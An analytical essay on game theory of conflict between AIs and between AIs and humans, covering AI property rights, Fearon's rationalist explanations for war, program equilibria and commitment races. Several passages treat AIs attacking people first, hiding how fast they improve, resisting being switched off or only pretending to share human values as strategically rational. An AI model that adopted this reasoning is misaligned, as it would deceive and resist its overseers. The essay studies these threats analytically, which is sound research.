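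Salib and Goldstein hope to avoid a last round by giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue. In their model, humans and an AI repeatedly choose between trading and attacking. Each trade is worth 3 to each side. An attack ends the game. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and its victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking at the start.

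These 5,000 points are the attacker's total for the whole game, so the model assumes that an attack wipes out everything the attacker earned from earlier trades. A three-round example in the article's appendix depends heavily on this assumption. Each trade is worth 4, and a lone attacker gets 10. Three trades are worth 12, so Salib and Goldstein find by backward induction that both sides can trade throughout, even though they know the third round is the last. But if an attacker kept the 8 it had earned from the first two trades, attacking in the third round would bring its total to 18. Both sides would then attack in the third round, and therefore also in the first. War may destroy much of what the two sides gained from trade, but an AI that wanted to discover prime numbers, one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, would still have the primes it had found.

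If attackers keep their earlier gains, trade from now on must be worth more than an attack. With an indefinite number of trades, 3/(1 − *w*) must be at least 5,000, so *w* must be at least 0.9994, compared with 1/3 in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (Filan, 2025), Salib describes humans and AIs as making this choice every day. On that timescale, they would have to expect trade to continue for at least about four and a half more years.

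Even that may not be enough if the AI will still be able to attack when trade ends. It could profit from trade and then seize people's resources, and people who foresaw this would have reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein accept that cooperation in their model requires a game with no predetermined number of rounds. They also use the last-round argument against a proposal to give AIs only basic protections, such as a right not to be shut down. They argue that if AIs expect people to eventually withdraw these protections and attack, the AIs will attack first.

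Salib and Goldstein's argument therefore depends on trade remaining valuable for a very long time. They argue that it could, even if AIs became better than people at everything. In one of their examples, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 because that half hour is worth $500 to her. The accountant has what economists call a comparative advantage in doing taxes. Likewise, an AI that was short of computer chips might hire people to maintain its servers so that it could use all its chips to find primes. An AI that was short of energy would have no such reason to hire people, because people need energy to live.

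Comparative advantage shows that some trade would benefit both sides, but not that it would be worth more to the AI than everything people own. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) agrees that a single-turn game is too simple a model of relations between people and AI, but warns that people will be unable to enforce any equilibrium once AI surpasses them. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI would attack if it could win while losing very little and gained nothing from trade, but they think such an AI would have to be extremely powerful.

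Valuable trade doesn't guarantee peace either. Salib and Goldstein point out that their game becomes a Stag Hunt, with mutual attack as a second equilibrium. They argue that risk dominance favours trade, but it does so only if trade is worth more than 6,000 to each side, which requires more than 2,000 trades. If trade is worth just 5,001, each side must be 99.9 percent sure that the other will not attack.

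A known end doesn't undermine cooperation if neither side would gain by attacking even then, because the players have no final betrayal to anticipate. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would automatically cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs tried to take over. For this to deter an AI, the AI would have to lose more from the damage than it could gain by attacking, and it must be unable to disable the system first.

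### The fear of being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI labs, argues that AIs would have reason to respect people's property even if people were no longer useful. He asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's roughly $1 trillion of property, and answers that everyone else would fear being next and would stop working and investing. AIs that took everything from people would likewise undermine confidence in their own property.

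In the interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan (2026) objected that AIs could distinguish those who still do useful work from those who don't, and that taking property from people who produce nothing would not discourage anyone's work. Assadi replied that today's useful AIs will also become obsolete as better ones replace them. He argued that they will then live off their savings, just as people would, and so will not want a precedent for taking property from those who are no longer useful.

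*Against Coercion* (2026) makes a similar argument for a contract that gives AIs legal personhood and property. It holds that the contract would protect AIs from each other as well as from people, so they would have reason to stay loyal even if they had only pretended to share human values.

Each kind of AI can foresee the end of its own usefulness, but the system of property has no last round as long as new kinds keep arriving. By the logic of the folk theorem, however, such a system could support many different rules. AIs might protect the savings of every retired AI and still take everything from people, if they all understood that taking from people set no precedent for taking from AIs. And if AI progress had a known limit, the AIs that reached it would never become obsolete. They would need some other reason to respect everyone else's property, and earlier generations could foresee this.

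## If fighting is wasteful, why would rational rivals fight?

People who discuss AI online often argue that sufficiently rational agents would never go to war. Two superintelligences could work out each side's odds of winning, divide what they were disputing in proportion to those odds, and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. If they couldn't agree on the odds, they could simulate the war and promise beforehand to accept the result.

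The argument assumes that the two sides can agree about who would win and can rely on each other's promises. Some of its defenders reply that an agent who couldn't make binding promises wouldn't count as rational enough. This reply makes the conclusion easier to reach, but only by adding an ability that the usual definition of rationality leaves out.

### A deal that both sides prefer to war

Political scientists have studied the same puzzle for states. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, agrees with the first part of the argument, that war is inefficient ex post, because both sides would have been better off with the same final result and no fighting. He shows that this implies, under fairly weak assumptions, that before a war there is always some deal both sides prefer to fighting.

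Suppose AIs A and B dispute some computing power worth 1. A would win a war with probability 0.7, the winner would take everything, and fighting would cost each side 0.1. War is then worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to A and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to B. Both prefer peace if A gets a share between 0.6 and 0.8, which Fearon calls the bargaining range. If *p* is A's chance of winning, the range runs from *p* minus A's costs to *p* plus B's costs, so its width is the total cost of the war. Fearon measures costs relative to the value of the prize, so even a mild war has high costs if the two sides have little to gain from each other.

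The AIs still have a bargaining problem, even though they agree on every fact. Dividing the computing power in proportion to their chances of winning would give A 0.7, but nothing in the model singles out that split. If A can seize a share and leave B to choose between accepting and fighting, A takes 0.8. If B can do the same, A is left with 0.6.

Fearon's result also assumes that neither side likes gambling with the stakes. Suppose instead that each AI values a share at its square, so that half of the computing power is worth only a quarter as much as all of it. A then needs a share of at least 0.77 to prefer peace and B needs at least 0.45, so no split can satisfy both. A perfectly rational AI could have such tastes. Fearon doubts that many leaders have had them, comparing such a leader to a compulsive gambler and naming Hitler as a possible exception.

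### Asking for more and risking a war

Even if a bargaining range exists, A may not know where it is. Suppose A would win with probability 0.7 if B is weak but only 0.3 if B is strong, and only B knows which it is. A demands a share, and B either accepts or fights. A weak B accepts any demand up to 0.8, while a strong B accepts nothing above 0.4. A therefore has two demands worth considering: 0.4, which B accepts whether weak or strong, and 0.8, which B accepts only if weak.

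| A's demand | A's payoff if B is weak | A's payoff if B is strong |
|---|---|---|
| **0.4** | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **0.8** | 0.8 | 0.2 (war) |

If A thinks that B is equally likely to be weak or strong, demanding 0.8 is worth 0.5 on average, while demanding 0.4 is worth only 0.4. A rational A therefore demands 0.8 and accepts an even chance of war. It would settle for 0.4 only if it thought the chance of a strong B was above two thirds. Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, show that the general threshold is *d*/(*d* + *c*), where *d* is the difference between A's chances against a weak B and a strong one, and *c* is the two sides' combined costs. Here that is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds.

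The two sides can also fight when they agree about the odds. Suppose both know that A would win with probability 0.7, but A doesn't know whether a war would reduce B's payoff by 0.1 or 0.3. If the reduction is 0.3, B would give up everything rather than fight. A therefore demands everything if it thinks 0.3 is more likely than 0.1. If the reduction is actually 0.1, B refuses and they fight.

An outsider who knew only what A knows could not predict whether war would break out. *War Is in the Error Term* argues on similar grounds that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

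### Why B can't just say that it is strong

Both sides would gain if a strong B could convince A that it is strong, since A would then ask for 0.4. But if saying "I am strong" got B a better deal, a weak B would say it too, so A has no reason to believe it. Fearon proves that when B's statements do not themselves affect either side's payoffs, the risk of war is the same as if B could not talk at all, at least in equilibria where A does not choose its demand at random.

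He finds this problem in the weeks before the First World War. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The German secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect. The Germans knew that Russia would have reason to say this whether or not it meant to fight.

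To be believed, B has to do something that a weak B would be unwilling to copy, such as mobilizing an army in a way that makes war more likely. Rational rivals may therefore risk war to show that they would fight. They may even fight one war to discourage others. Fearon suggests that small nations such as the Finns and the Chechens have fought hopeless wars partly to show that they are hard to subdue.

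If B could prove its strength, it would not need to take such risks. A strong B would offer the proof and A would ask for 0.4. A B that offered no proof would reveal that it was weak, and A would ask for 0.8. There would be no war in either case. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, notes that the mere possibility of proof can sometimes lead everyone to disclose everything in this way. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human abilities.)

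But a rival may be unable to prove its strength without weakening itself. In 1904 most observers expected Russia to defeat Japan easily, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had excellent intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. Fearon argues that Japan could not have used this knowledge to get a better deal, because explaining how it planned to win would have made it less likely to win. An AI whose strength lay in an undiscovered flaw in its rival's software would be in the same position, since the rival could fix the flaw once it saw the proof.

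Clifton suggests that the AIs could get around this by making copies of themselves, letting the copies inspect each other, and having them report only what is needed to reach a bargain. Both sides would have to trust the arrangement.

### When the balance of power is shifting

Suppose now that there are no secrets. A and B will divide a prize of 1 this year and another prize of 1 next year. A would win a war this year with probability 0.9, but B is growing stronger, so A's chance next year will be only 0.3. A war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and whoever wins a war this year takes both prizes.

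Fighting now is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.7 to A. To prevent an attack, B can give A the whole of this year's prize and promise it a share of next year's. But next year B could get 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 by fighting, so it will not leave A more than 0.4. A can therefore count on at most 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 without fighting, which is less than 1.7, so it attacks.

This war is still wasteful. B expects only 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from it, so both would prefer a deal that gave A 1.8 and B 0.2. But the deal would require B to hand over 0.8 next year, when both know B will be strong enough to refuse. The estimate of 1.4 for A is itself generous, because it assumes that A gets the best terms B would accept next year. In Fearon's model, the rising side makes the offers, so A could expect only 0.2 next year and 1.2 in total.

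A attacks because it fears the terms it would have to accept next year, even though that bargain would be peaceful. Fearon sees this motive in Germany's willingness to risk war in 1914. A stronger Russia might never have invaded, but it would have pressed harder in the Balkans, and Germany could not have believed a Russian promise of restraint. Fearon doubts, however, that this motive was enough to cause the war without miscalculation about who would fight.

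B would gain if it could limit its own growth. If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.6, B could credibly promise A a share of up to 0.7 next year, and peace would be worth as much to A as war. Fearon points out that when European powers grew, they sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains, which gave the rivals less reason to attack.

A concession can also cause the shift in power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland that he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they thought the islands would give him the bargaining power to press them for more, and a destructive war followed.

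A large advantage from striking first creates a similar problem. Suppose A would win with probability 0.8 if it attacked first but only 0.5 if B did, and that fighting still reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. If the prize is worth 1, A will keep the peace only if it gets at least 0.7, and B only if it gets at least 0.4. These shares add up to more than the whole prize, so no division satisfies both. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages between states have rarely been this large, and have more often made war more likely by narrowing the range of divisions both sides would accept.

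### Prizes that cannot be shared

Some prizes, such as a throne or a holy site, may be impossible to divide. Fearon accepts that this could make war rational but thinks it seldom does, because the parties can usually offer money, trade concessions on other issues, or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate building contracts.

In the first example, both sides would prefer a lottery that gave A the whole prize with probability 0.7 to war. But if A lost the draw, it would have nothing and could still get 0.6 by fighting, so it has to be bound to the result in advance. For this kind of reason, Powell (2006) argues that we should treat indivisible prizes as commitment problems, not as a separate explanation for war.

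### Can rational rivals disagree about who would win?

In the cases so far, one side knew more than the other or both agreed about the odds. Another common explanation for war is mutual optimism, in which each side overrates its chances. If A and B each expect to win with probability 0.7, each wants at least 0.6 of what is in dispute, and no division can satisfy both.

A theorem that Robert Aumann published in 1976 seems to rule this out for rational agents. If two agents, A and B, start from the same probabilities (a common prior), and their estimates of the chance of some event are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal. If A's estimate is 0.7 and this is common knowledge, A would make the same estimate in every possibility that their common knowledge leaves open, whatever private information it had there. So 0.7 must also be the average chance over all those possibilities. B's estimate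 must be an average over the same possibilities, and because A and B share a prior, the two averages are equal.

The theorem applies only if the estimates are common knowledge. In the earlier example, a strong B knew that A would win with probability 0.3, while A put its own chance at 0.5 because it couldn't tell whether B was strong. They had a common prior, but A did not know B's estimate until B refused the demand.

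Fey and Ramsay argue in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) that the decision to fight reveals enough to end the disagreement. They illustrate this with a game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree to play, the one with the higher number wins 1 from the other, and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens.

Two rational players will never play, however good their rolls. Alice might think a 4 is good enough, since it beats three of Bob's six possible numbers and loses to only two. But Bob can reason the same way, so he will play only with a 4 or more, and against those numbers a 4 can at best tie. Both should therefore decline with a 4. A 5 is then too weak as well, because it can only tie or lose. That leaves the 6s, which can only tie with each other, and a tie doesn't cover the fee.

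Fey and Ramsay prove a general version for war. They assume that the two sides have a common prior, both know when they are about to fight, and can each insist on a settlement instead. In an equilibrium with war, each side would have to expect more from fighting than from settling, even after taking the other's willingness to fight into account. But averaged over all the situations in which they fight, their chances of winning add up to 1, and so do their shares under a settlement. They can't both gain on average, and war also has costs, so there is no such equilibrium.

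Human leaders may not reason this carefully. Fearon knows of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis lowered their estimate of their chances of winning because the other side had refused to back down. He suspects that limits on reasoning explain more disagreements about military strength than secrets do. If he is right, ideally rational AIs would avoid some of the wars that people have fought.

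### Who can insist on peace?

Slantchev and Tarar object to the assumption that either side can insist on a settlement. In Fey and Ramsay's model, one side can impose peace on a rival that would do better by fighting, so the absence of war is unsurprising, but real states can usually attack whether or not their enemy agrees.

Slantchev and Tarar defend mutual optimism as an explanation for war, using a model like the one in which A chose between demanding 0.4 and 0.8. In their model, war occurs only if B is strong and A is confident enough that B is weak, which they count as optimism on both sides. A and B are both fully rational and share a common prior.

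Fey and Ramsay object that in models like this, A stops being optimistic when B refuses. Now that A knows B is strong, it would like to ask for 0.4 instead, but the rules of the model don't allow it. Slantchev and Tarar answer that A may still have some optimism, since B might be weak, fairly strong or very strong, and a refusal may rule out only that B is weak. They also argue that if A could always stop a war by making another offer, it would never have to concede anything, and B could be stuck forever with terms worse than war. A offers reasonable terms only because a refusal might lead to war. That risk also makes refusals informative, because a weak B would refuse too if A always lowered its demand afterward.

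In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), Fey and Ramsay consider models in which either side can start a war. They conclude that mutual optimism is neither always necessary nor always sufficient for war. The disagreement is partly about what counts as mutual optimism, since both pairs of authors accept that private information can lead to war when one side can attack alone. Assuming that one side can attack alone seems more realistic for AIs, because two AIs that could launch cyberattacks on each other would not need to agree to fight.

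### The common prior

Both Aumann's theorem and the dice game require the players to start from the same probabilities. Suppose two AIs have shared every piece of evidence about each other, and each still thinks it would win with probability 0.7, because their training left them with different assumptions about which weapons matter most. Each knows that the other disagrees, so neither learns anything from the other's willingness to fight. Their minimum demands still add up to 1.2, so they have no bargaining range.

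Fearon would not call both of these AIs rational. He follows John Harsanyi in holding that rational agents with the same information must reach the same conclusions, and he treats disagreement that different information doesn't explain as a failure to cope with complexity. He describes this as a strict but standard definition. If rationality only means maximizing expected utility, both AIs qualify, and a common prior is a further assumption.

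Political scientists disagree about how useful that assumption is. Smith and Stam questioned it in 2004. In *The Common Priors Assumption* (2006), Fey and Ramsay replied that one can build consistent models without it, but that Smith and Stam had claimed too much. Fey and Ramsay's theorem holds under some departures from a common prior, including those that amount to ignoring bad news, but not under all of them, as the example of the two stubborn AIs shows.

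Agents with different priors tend to move toward agreement as they gain experience, but two AIs would have little relevant experience before the first war of its kind, when agreement would be most useful.

### A list of every cause

Clifton builds on Fearon's work to list all the ways in which rational agents can end up in a costly conflict.

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Private information that an agent can't or won't disclose | A demands too much from a strong B |
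| Inability to commit to cooperating | A attacks before B grows stronger |
| An indivisible prize and no way to draw lots for it | Two states claim one holy site |
| Settling into a bad equilibrium when a better one exists | Both hunters go for hares |
| Miscoordination | Both AIs in Chicken expect the other to yield |
| Fear that the other side punishes cooperation | An AI defects because it thinks cooperating would provoke something worse |

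The agents may predict each other's strategies correctly in the first four cases, but they don't in the last two. Clifton considers the fourth unlikely and the sixth implausible, and focuses on private information, commitment and miscoordination.

The argument that the list is complete starts with agents who have no secrets. Ehud Kalai and colleagues showed in 2010 that if such agents can make their commitments conditional on each other's and can draw lots together, they have an efficient equilibrium. So if every equilibrium is wasteful, the agents must have secrets, be unable to make such commitments or be unable to draw lots together. If an efficient equilibrium exists and they still waste something, they have either settled into a worse equilibrium or failed to reach any equilibrium.

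Miscoordination is the main addition to Fearon's account. Fearon finds it far-fetched that two states would fail to coordinate in a Stag Hunt if they could talk. This is plausible, but talking helps less when rivals have a bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and Clifton treat the two situations separately in *Sufficient Conditions for Cooperation Between Rational Agents*, and conclude that devices for making commitments and disclosing secrets would help AIs cooperate but not be enough.

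All of this assumes that both sides lose by fighting, but an AI that valued its rival's suffering for its own sake might not. Clifton thinks such extreme cases are unlikely but warns that milder spite would also make deals harder to reach, because the rival's suffering would make up for part of the spiteful side's own losses in a war. Training could encourage spite if it rewarded AIs for outperforming their opponents, since harming an opponent would then improve an AI's score.

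### Why people and AIs might fail to make a deal

In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, Simon Goldstein (2025) applies Fearon's model to people and AIs with roughly human-level power. He argues that information failures and commitment problems are especially likely between them. Far stronger AIs might lose so little by fighting that the model would no longer apply, just as it doesn't apply to people who step on anthills.

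Several of his reasons concern how hard it would be to forecast a war's result. A benchmark score doesn't translate into a chance of victory. There has never been such a war, it might be fought largely over data and networks, and biological weapons would be useless against one side. People also don't understand well how AIs work, and AIs may behave differently in a war than they did in tests.

Goldstein recognizes that this uncertainty would not cause a war if both sides were uncertain in the same way. If people and AIs both put the chance of an AI victory at one half, they have a bargaining range, however little they know. He therefore adds reasons to expect the two sides to disagree. AIs might analyse the same evidence differently, which would mean that the two sides lacked a common prior or were not equally good at reasoning. People might be overconfident because they think of AIs as tools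 that will never resist. Either side might bluff, which is easier when nobody can check. An AI might also know more about its own abilities than people do, as B did in the example, although an untested AI might be unsure of them too.

His case for commitment problems seems stronger to me, because it doesn't depend on anyone being mistaken. AIs improve as developers use more computing power and data, they sometimes gain new abilities suddenly, and they may eventually speed up their own development. In the two-year example, people would be in A's position and AIs in B's. The better people's chances of winning are now, and the faster they expect those chances to fall, the more reason they have to attack early. AIs that foresee this have a reason to attack first or to hide how fast they are improving.

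The most obvious compromises between people and an AI would themselves shift power. People might want to be able to switch the AI off, and the AI might want permission to improve itself. Whichever side gave way would be weaker in every later negotiation, much as Finland would have been weaker after giving up the islands.

Goldstein also argues that a war between people and AIs would be hard to limit. He models the choice between limited and total war as a Stag Hunt in which each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. A side that alone wages total war gets 0.3, and its victim gets 0. Holding back is therefore better only if a side is more than 50 percent sure that the other will do the same. States have limited their wars with the help of focal points, such as coastlines, the distinction between soldiers and civilians, and the taboo on nuclear weapons. Many of these depend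 on each side having something similar to lose. An AI may have no cities or civilians, and its data centres may be inside human cities.

Some of his remedies follow directly from the model. Better tests of AI abilities and more war games would help the two sides agree about the odds, and a cap on the growth of AI abilities would reduce shifts in power. The cap would have to be enforceable, because the rising side could break a promise to keep to it. Other remedies are more speculative, such as giving AIs a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that the two sides would have a border to respect.

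### What greater capability would change

More capable AIs would probably be better at estimating each other's strength. Suppose A could narrow its chance of winning to either 0.7 or 0.65, instead of 0.7 or 0.3. The formula for A's threshold then gives 0.05/0.25, so A makes the larger demand only if it thinks B is less than 20 percent likely to be the stronger type. A accepts a smaller risk of war because it has less to gain from a successful demand.

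Greater capability could also make war less wasteful. Suppose A's chance of winning is again either 0.7 or 0.3, but each side loses only 0.01 from fighting. A now makes the larger demand as long as it thinks the chance that B will fight is below about 95 percent, up from two thirds. Each war would waste less, but there could be many more wars, and the model doesn't count harm to bystanders.

An AI that could read its rival's code would be harder to deceive, but a more capable rival might also be better at deceiving it. Clifton adds that some AIs may be too complex for anyone to determine how willing they are to fight without running simulations that need a great deal of computing power. More secure computers would not make these AIs easier to assess.

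Shifts in power could become less dangerous if AIs could bind themselves to agreements, for example by jointly building a successor designed to carry out a treaty. But self-improving AIs could make those shifts larger and faster, and a rival that expected to fall hopelessly behind within a month would have little time to negotiate. Binding commitments also create dangers, because an AI can use them to make threats, and two AIs may commit themselves to incompatible demands.

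Clifton points out that AIs may be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can inspect each other's workings or build trustworthy successors. Until then, they might be little better than people at avoiding war. An AI that could make itself easier to inspect might also delay doing so if the work was slow and a rival was using the time to get ahead.

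## Do binding commitments and readable code guarantee a settlement?

Several of the wars described so far happened because one side could not rely on the other's promises. AIs may have a solution that states lack. If an AI can show its rival the program that will make its decisions, and can't change that program afterwards, the rival can check a promise by reading the code. An AI could then promise to cooperate if its rival's code contains a similar promise.

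### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied games in which each player submits a computer program to play for them, and each program can read the other's text before it picks a move. He took the idea from von Neumann, who explained in the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

Suppose two AIs play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, and each submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. The programs match, so both cooperate and each AI gets a payoff of 3. An AI that submitted any other program would face defection and get at most 1. The two programs are therefore best responses to each other, and Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), the same program already appears in works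 by McAfee (1984), Howard (1988) and Rubinstein (1998).

The AIs are no more rational than before, and cooperating unconditionally would still be a mistake, but they now have another option. They don't need an unusual decision theory to use it, because submitting the program causes the other program to cooperate.

Mutual defection remains possible. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that any equilibrium without randomness is still an equilibrium when played by two programs that ignore each other, so two programs that always defect are in equilibrium. But an AI loses nothing by trying the cooperative program against a rival that always defects, because its program defects too and it still gets a payoff of 1.

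### Sturdier programs

A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is fragile. If two AIs write it separately and one adds a blank line, the programs defect against each other.

One alternative is a program that searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) develops this approach. The simplest such program is called FairBot. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first find a proof about the other. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, who showed that if a formal system can prove that a particular statement is true if it is provable, the system can also prove the statement.

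If the statement that both FairBots cooperate were provable, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate and the statement would be true. The formal system can reproduce this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate, even if their code looks quite different. A rival can't exploit a FairBot whose proofs are sound, because the FairBot cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it. In 2019, Andrew Critch extended Löb's theorem to programs with limited computing resources.

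Another approach uses simulation. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a version of FairBot that cooperates with a small probability, say 5 percent, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain has a 5 percent chance of stopping at every step, so it lasts about 20 steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and all the others copy it.

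With the payoffs used here, this is an equilibrium if the programs simulate each other at least one third of the time. The same threshold applies to the chance of another round in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

A program that simulates its rivals can deal with ones too complicated to prove anything about, if it can run them. It has more trouble with three players. If each program simulates both of the others 95 percent of the time, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the simulations can multiply without end. Theorists usually rule out such problems by assumption. For example, *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) assumes that all programs halt, or that a program that never halts counts as defecting.

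### More good outcomes, and more bad ones

Conditional promises can contradict each other. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements. The paper avoids this problem by making each commitment depend on the text of the other commitment rather than on the action it produces.

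"A Commitment Folk Theorem" proves that every finite two-player game has a set of voluntary commitments that lets the players reach, in equilibrium, any outcome that gives each player at least what she could get even if the other player tried to minimize her payoff. This includes outcomes that depend on a shared lottery. Tennenholtz had proved a similar result for players who can only randomize independently.

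The proof uses a contract in which each player names a lottery, picks a random number between 0 and 1, and chooses a fallback move. If both name the same lottery, they add their numbers, drop any whole part, and use the result to decide the draw. For example, two AIs in Chicken might agree that A insists and B yields if the result is below 0.5, and the reverse otherwise. If they pick 0.7 and 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the result is 0.3, so A insists. Neither can rig the draw, because the result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 as long as one of them picks at random. If they name different lotteries, they play their fallback moves, which they choose so that neither gains by refusing to agree.

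A similar result holds when the players have secrets, if they can also make disclosure conditional, as *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* shows.

The theorem shows that efficient outcomes are possible, but not which outcome the AIs will reach. In Chicken, an AI can always get at least 20 by yielding, and its rival can hold it to 20 by insisting. Every efficient division that gives each AI at least 20 is therefore an equilibrium, from 80 for A and 20 for B to the reverse. Many wasteful agreements are equilibria too. For example, the AIs could both agree to a lottery with a 40 percent chance of sharing and a 60 percent chance of fighting, which is worth only 20 to each. Neither would gain by refusing, because the other would then insist and the one that refused could get no more than 20.

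Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the players need a great deal of coordination because there are so many equilibria. They compare the situation to an estate agent's office with a huge stack of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They think the two will probably manage this if they can talk first, as people usually do. But if talks fail, buyers and sellers can often deal with someone else, and they can usually come back the next day. Two AIs that have locked in different contracts may be unable to do either.

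### Why Chicken stays open

Here are three possible programs for playing Chicken over computing power. The first always insists. The second, the sharer, yields to exact copies of itself, so that they split it, and insists against every other program. The third, the opportunist, yields only to the first, since fighting it would be pointless.

| Chicken between programs | Always insist | Sharer | Opportunist |
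|---|---|---|---|
| **Always insist** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 80, 20 |
| **Sharer** | 0, 0 | 50, 50 | 0, 0 |
| **Opportunist** | 20, 80 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Suppose each AI thinks its rival is equally likely to submit any of the three programs. The program that always insists then gets about 27 on average, the sharer about 17 and the opportunist about 7. No other program can get more than 20. Both AIs therefore submit the program that always insists, and they fight. Each program can read the other perfectly, but neither contains an instruction to back down.

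The example is similar to one in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024). Two AI assistants are arranging a meeting, and each insists on its own employer's favourite time because it expects the other to be an opportunist. The meeting never happens, although both employers would have preferred a third time to not meeting at all.

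In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an offer to cooperate conditionally is cheap because a rival that turns it down can do no more harm than it would have done anyway. In Chicken, the sharer gives up the chance of 80 against an opportunist and gets 0 instead of 20 against a rival that always insists. Chicken is also a bargaining problem. (Lotteries can turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into one too, because an AI could hold out for a contract that sometimes lets it defect while the other cooperates.)

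### The race to commit

Moving first is an advantage in Chicken, so each AI wants to be the first to commit to insisting. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents who choose purely by expected consequences can get caught in a race to commit as soon as possible, and that the results can be disastrous if they commit too soon. Such an agent will yield to a rival that has already committed to insisting, even if the rival did so only to exploit it, because it doesn't care whether the rival's malice is why its options are bad. Rivals therefore benefit from committing early.

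Two AIs racing to commit first can both end up bound to incompatible demands. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives the example of two AIs that can each build a successor bound to demand 60 percent of some resource. If it takes time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out. Faster AIs might not avoid this problem, because they could make commitments sooner as well as verify them sooner.

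Clifton notes that more credible commitments don't solve this problem, because agents will sometimes have to commit while unsure what others have committed to. More credibility could even increase the losses from conflict by encouraging agents to commit to carrying out threats.

### Why flexible programs can still clash

A clever AI might avoid locking in a rigid demand by committing to a program that adapts to whatever its rival has done. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, models this possibility in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026). In the model, bargaining begins once each AI knows which program the other has settled on. Before then, an AI can commit to all or part of a program, learn or refuse to learn the other's commitments, and prepare by thinking or developing new abilities. The AIs don't have to act at the same time. The model assumes that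 all commitments are credible and that there is no private information, so a conflict can't result from private information or a lack of credibility.

Suppose AI B wants to read A's program before choosing its own. DiGiovanni argues that this gives A a reason to make its program demand more if B looked first. B would probably look only if it meant to adapt to what it saw, and an AI that adapts will probably give way. B can foresee this. If it looks, it avoids a fight but may get only 20. If it commits to insisting without looking, it gets 80 if A's program gives way and 0 if not. Committing without looking is therefore better on average if B thinks there is more than a one-in-four chance that A's program will give way.

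B could also avoid looking and submit a program that starts with a high demand but backs down if the demands clash. But then A has a reason to make its program demand more from any program that backs down after a clash, so B may again prefer a program that doesn't back down.

DiGiovanni does not claim that clashes are inevitable or that it is always rational to risk one. A cautious B might well look first and accept 20. But an AI that can make flexible commitments may not want to, because flexibility can cost it a better deal. (The AIs could also avoid a clash if they reasoned so similarly that each could treat its own choice as deciding the other's, but this requires more than the same decision theory.)

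### Why these programs may not be in equilibrium

DiGiovanni thinks this is a reason not to assume that AIs will reach a Nash equilibrium, even one between programs. For each program to be a best response to the other, each AI would need a good idea of what the other will submit. But each has a reason not to find out before committing, because knowing could leave it in an equilibrium it likes less. DiGiovanni knows of no standard argument for equilibrium that takes this incentive into account.

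DiGiovanni doubts that past behaviour would be clear enough evidence for well-calibrated AIs to predict each other without reading any programs. B's past decisions depended on what B expected of others at the time, and those expectations have presumably changed since. He also doubts that A could predict B by considering what A itself would do in B's place. He finds it more realistic that rational agents form several clusters, and that similarity lets an agent predict members of its own cluster but not outsiders.

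He would rather follow Stalnaker and ask what each AI would plausibly believe about the other. This approach makes clashes between AIs harder to forecast, because they depend on beliefs nobody can yet measure. If most AIs expected each other to demand half, clashes might be rare.

### Fair splits and fair offers

A common proposal is to commit to a fair division and penalize unfair demands. Suppose two AIs, A and B, are dividing computing power worth 100, and a fight would leave both with nothing. B commits to accepting any demand from A up to 50 and to rejecting larger ones just often enough that A gains nothing by making them. If A demands 80, B accepts slightly less than 62.5 percent of the time, so A expects slightly less than 50. If A knows this, it will demand 50.

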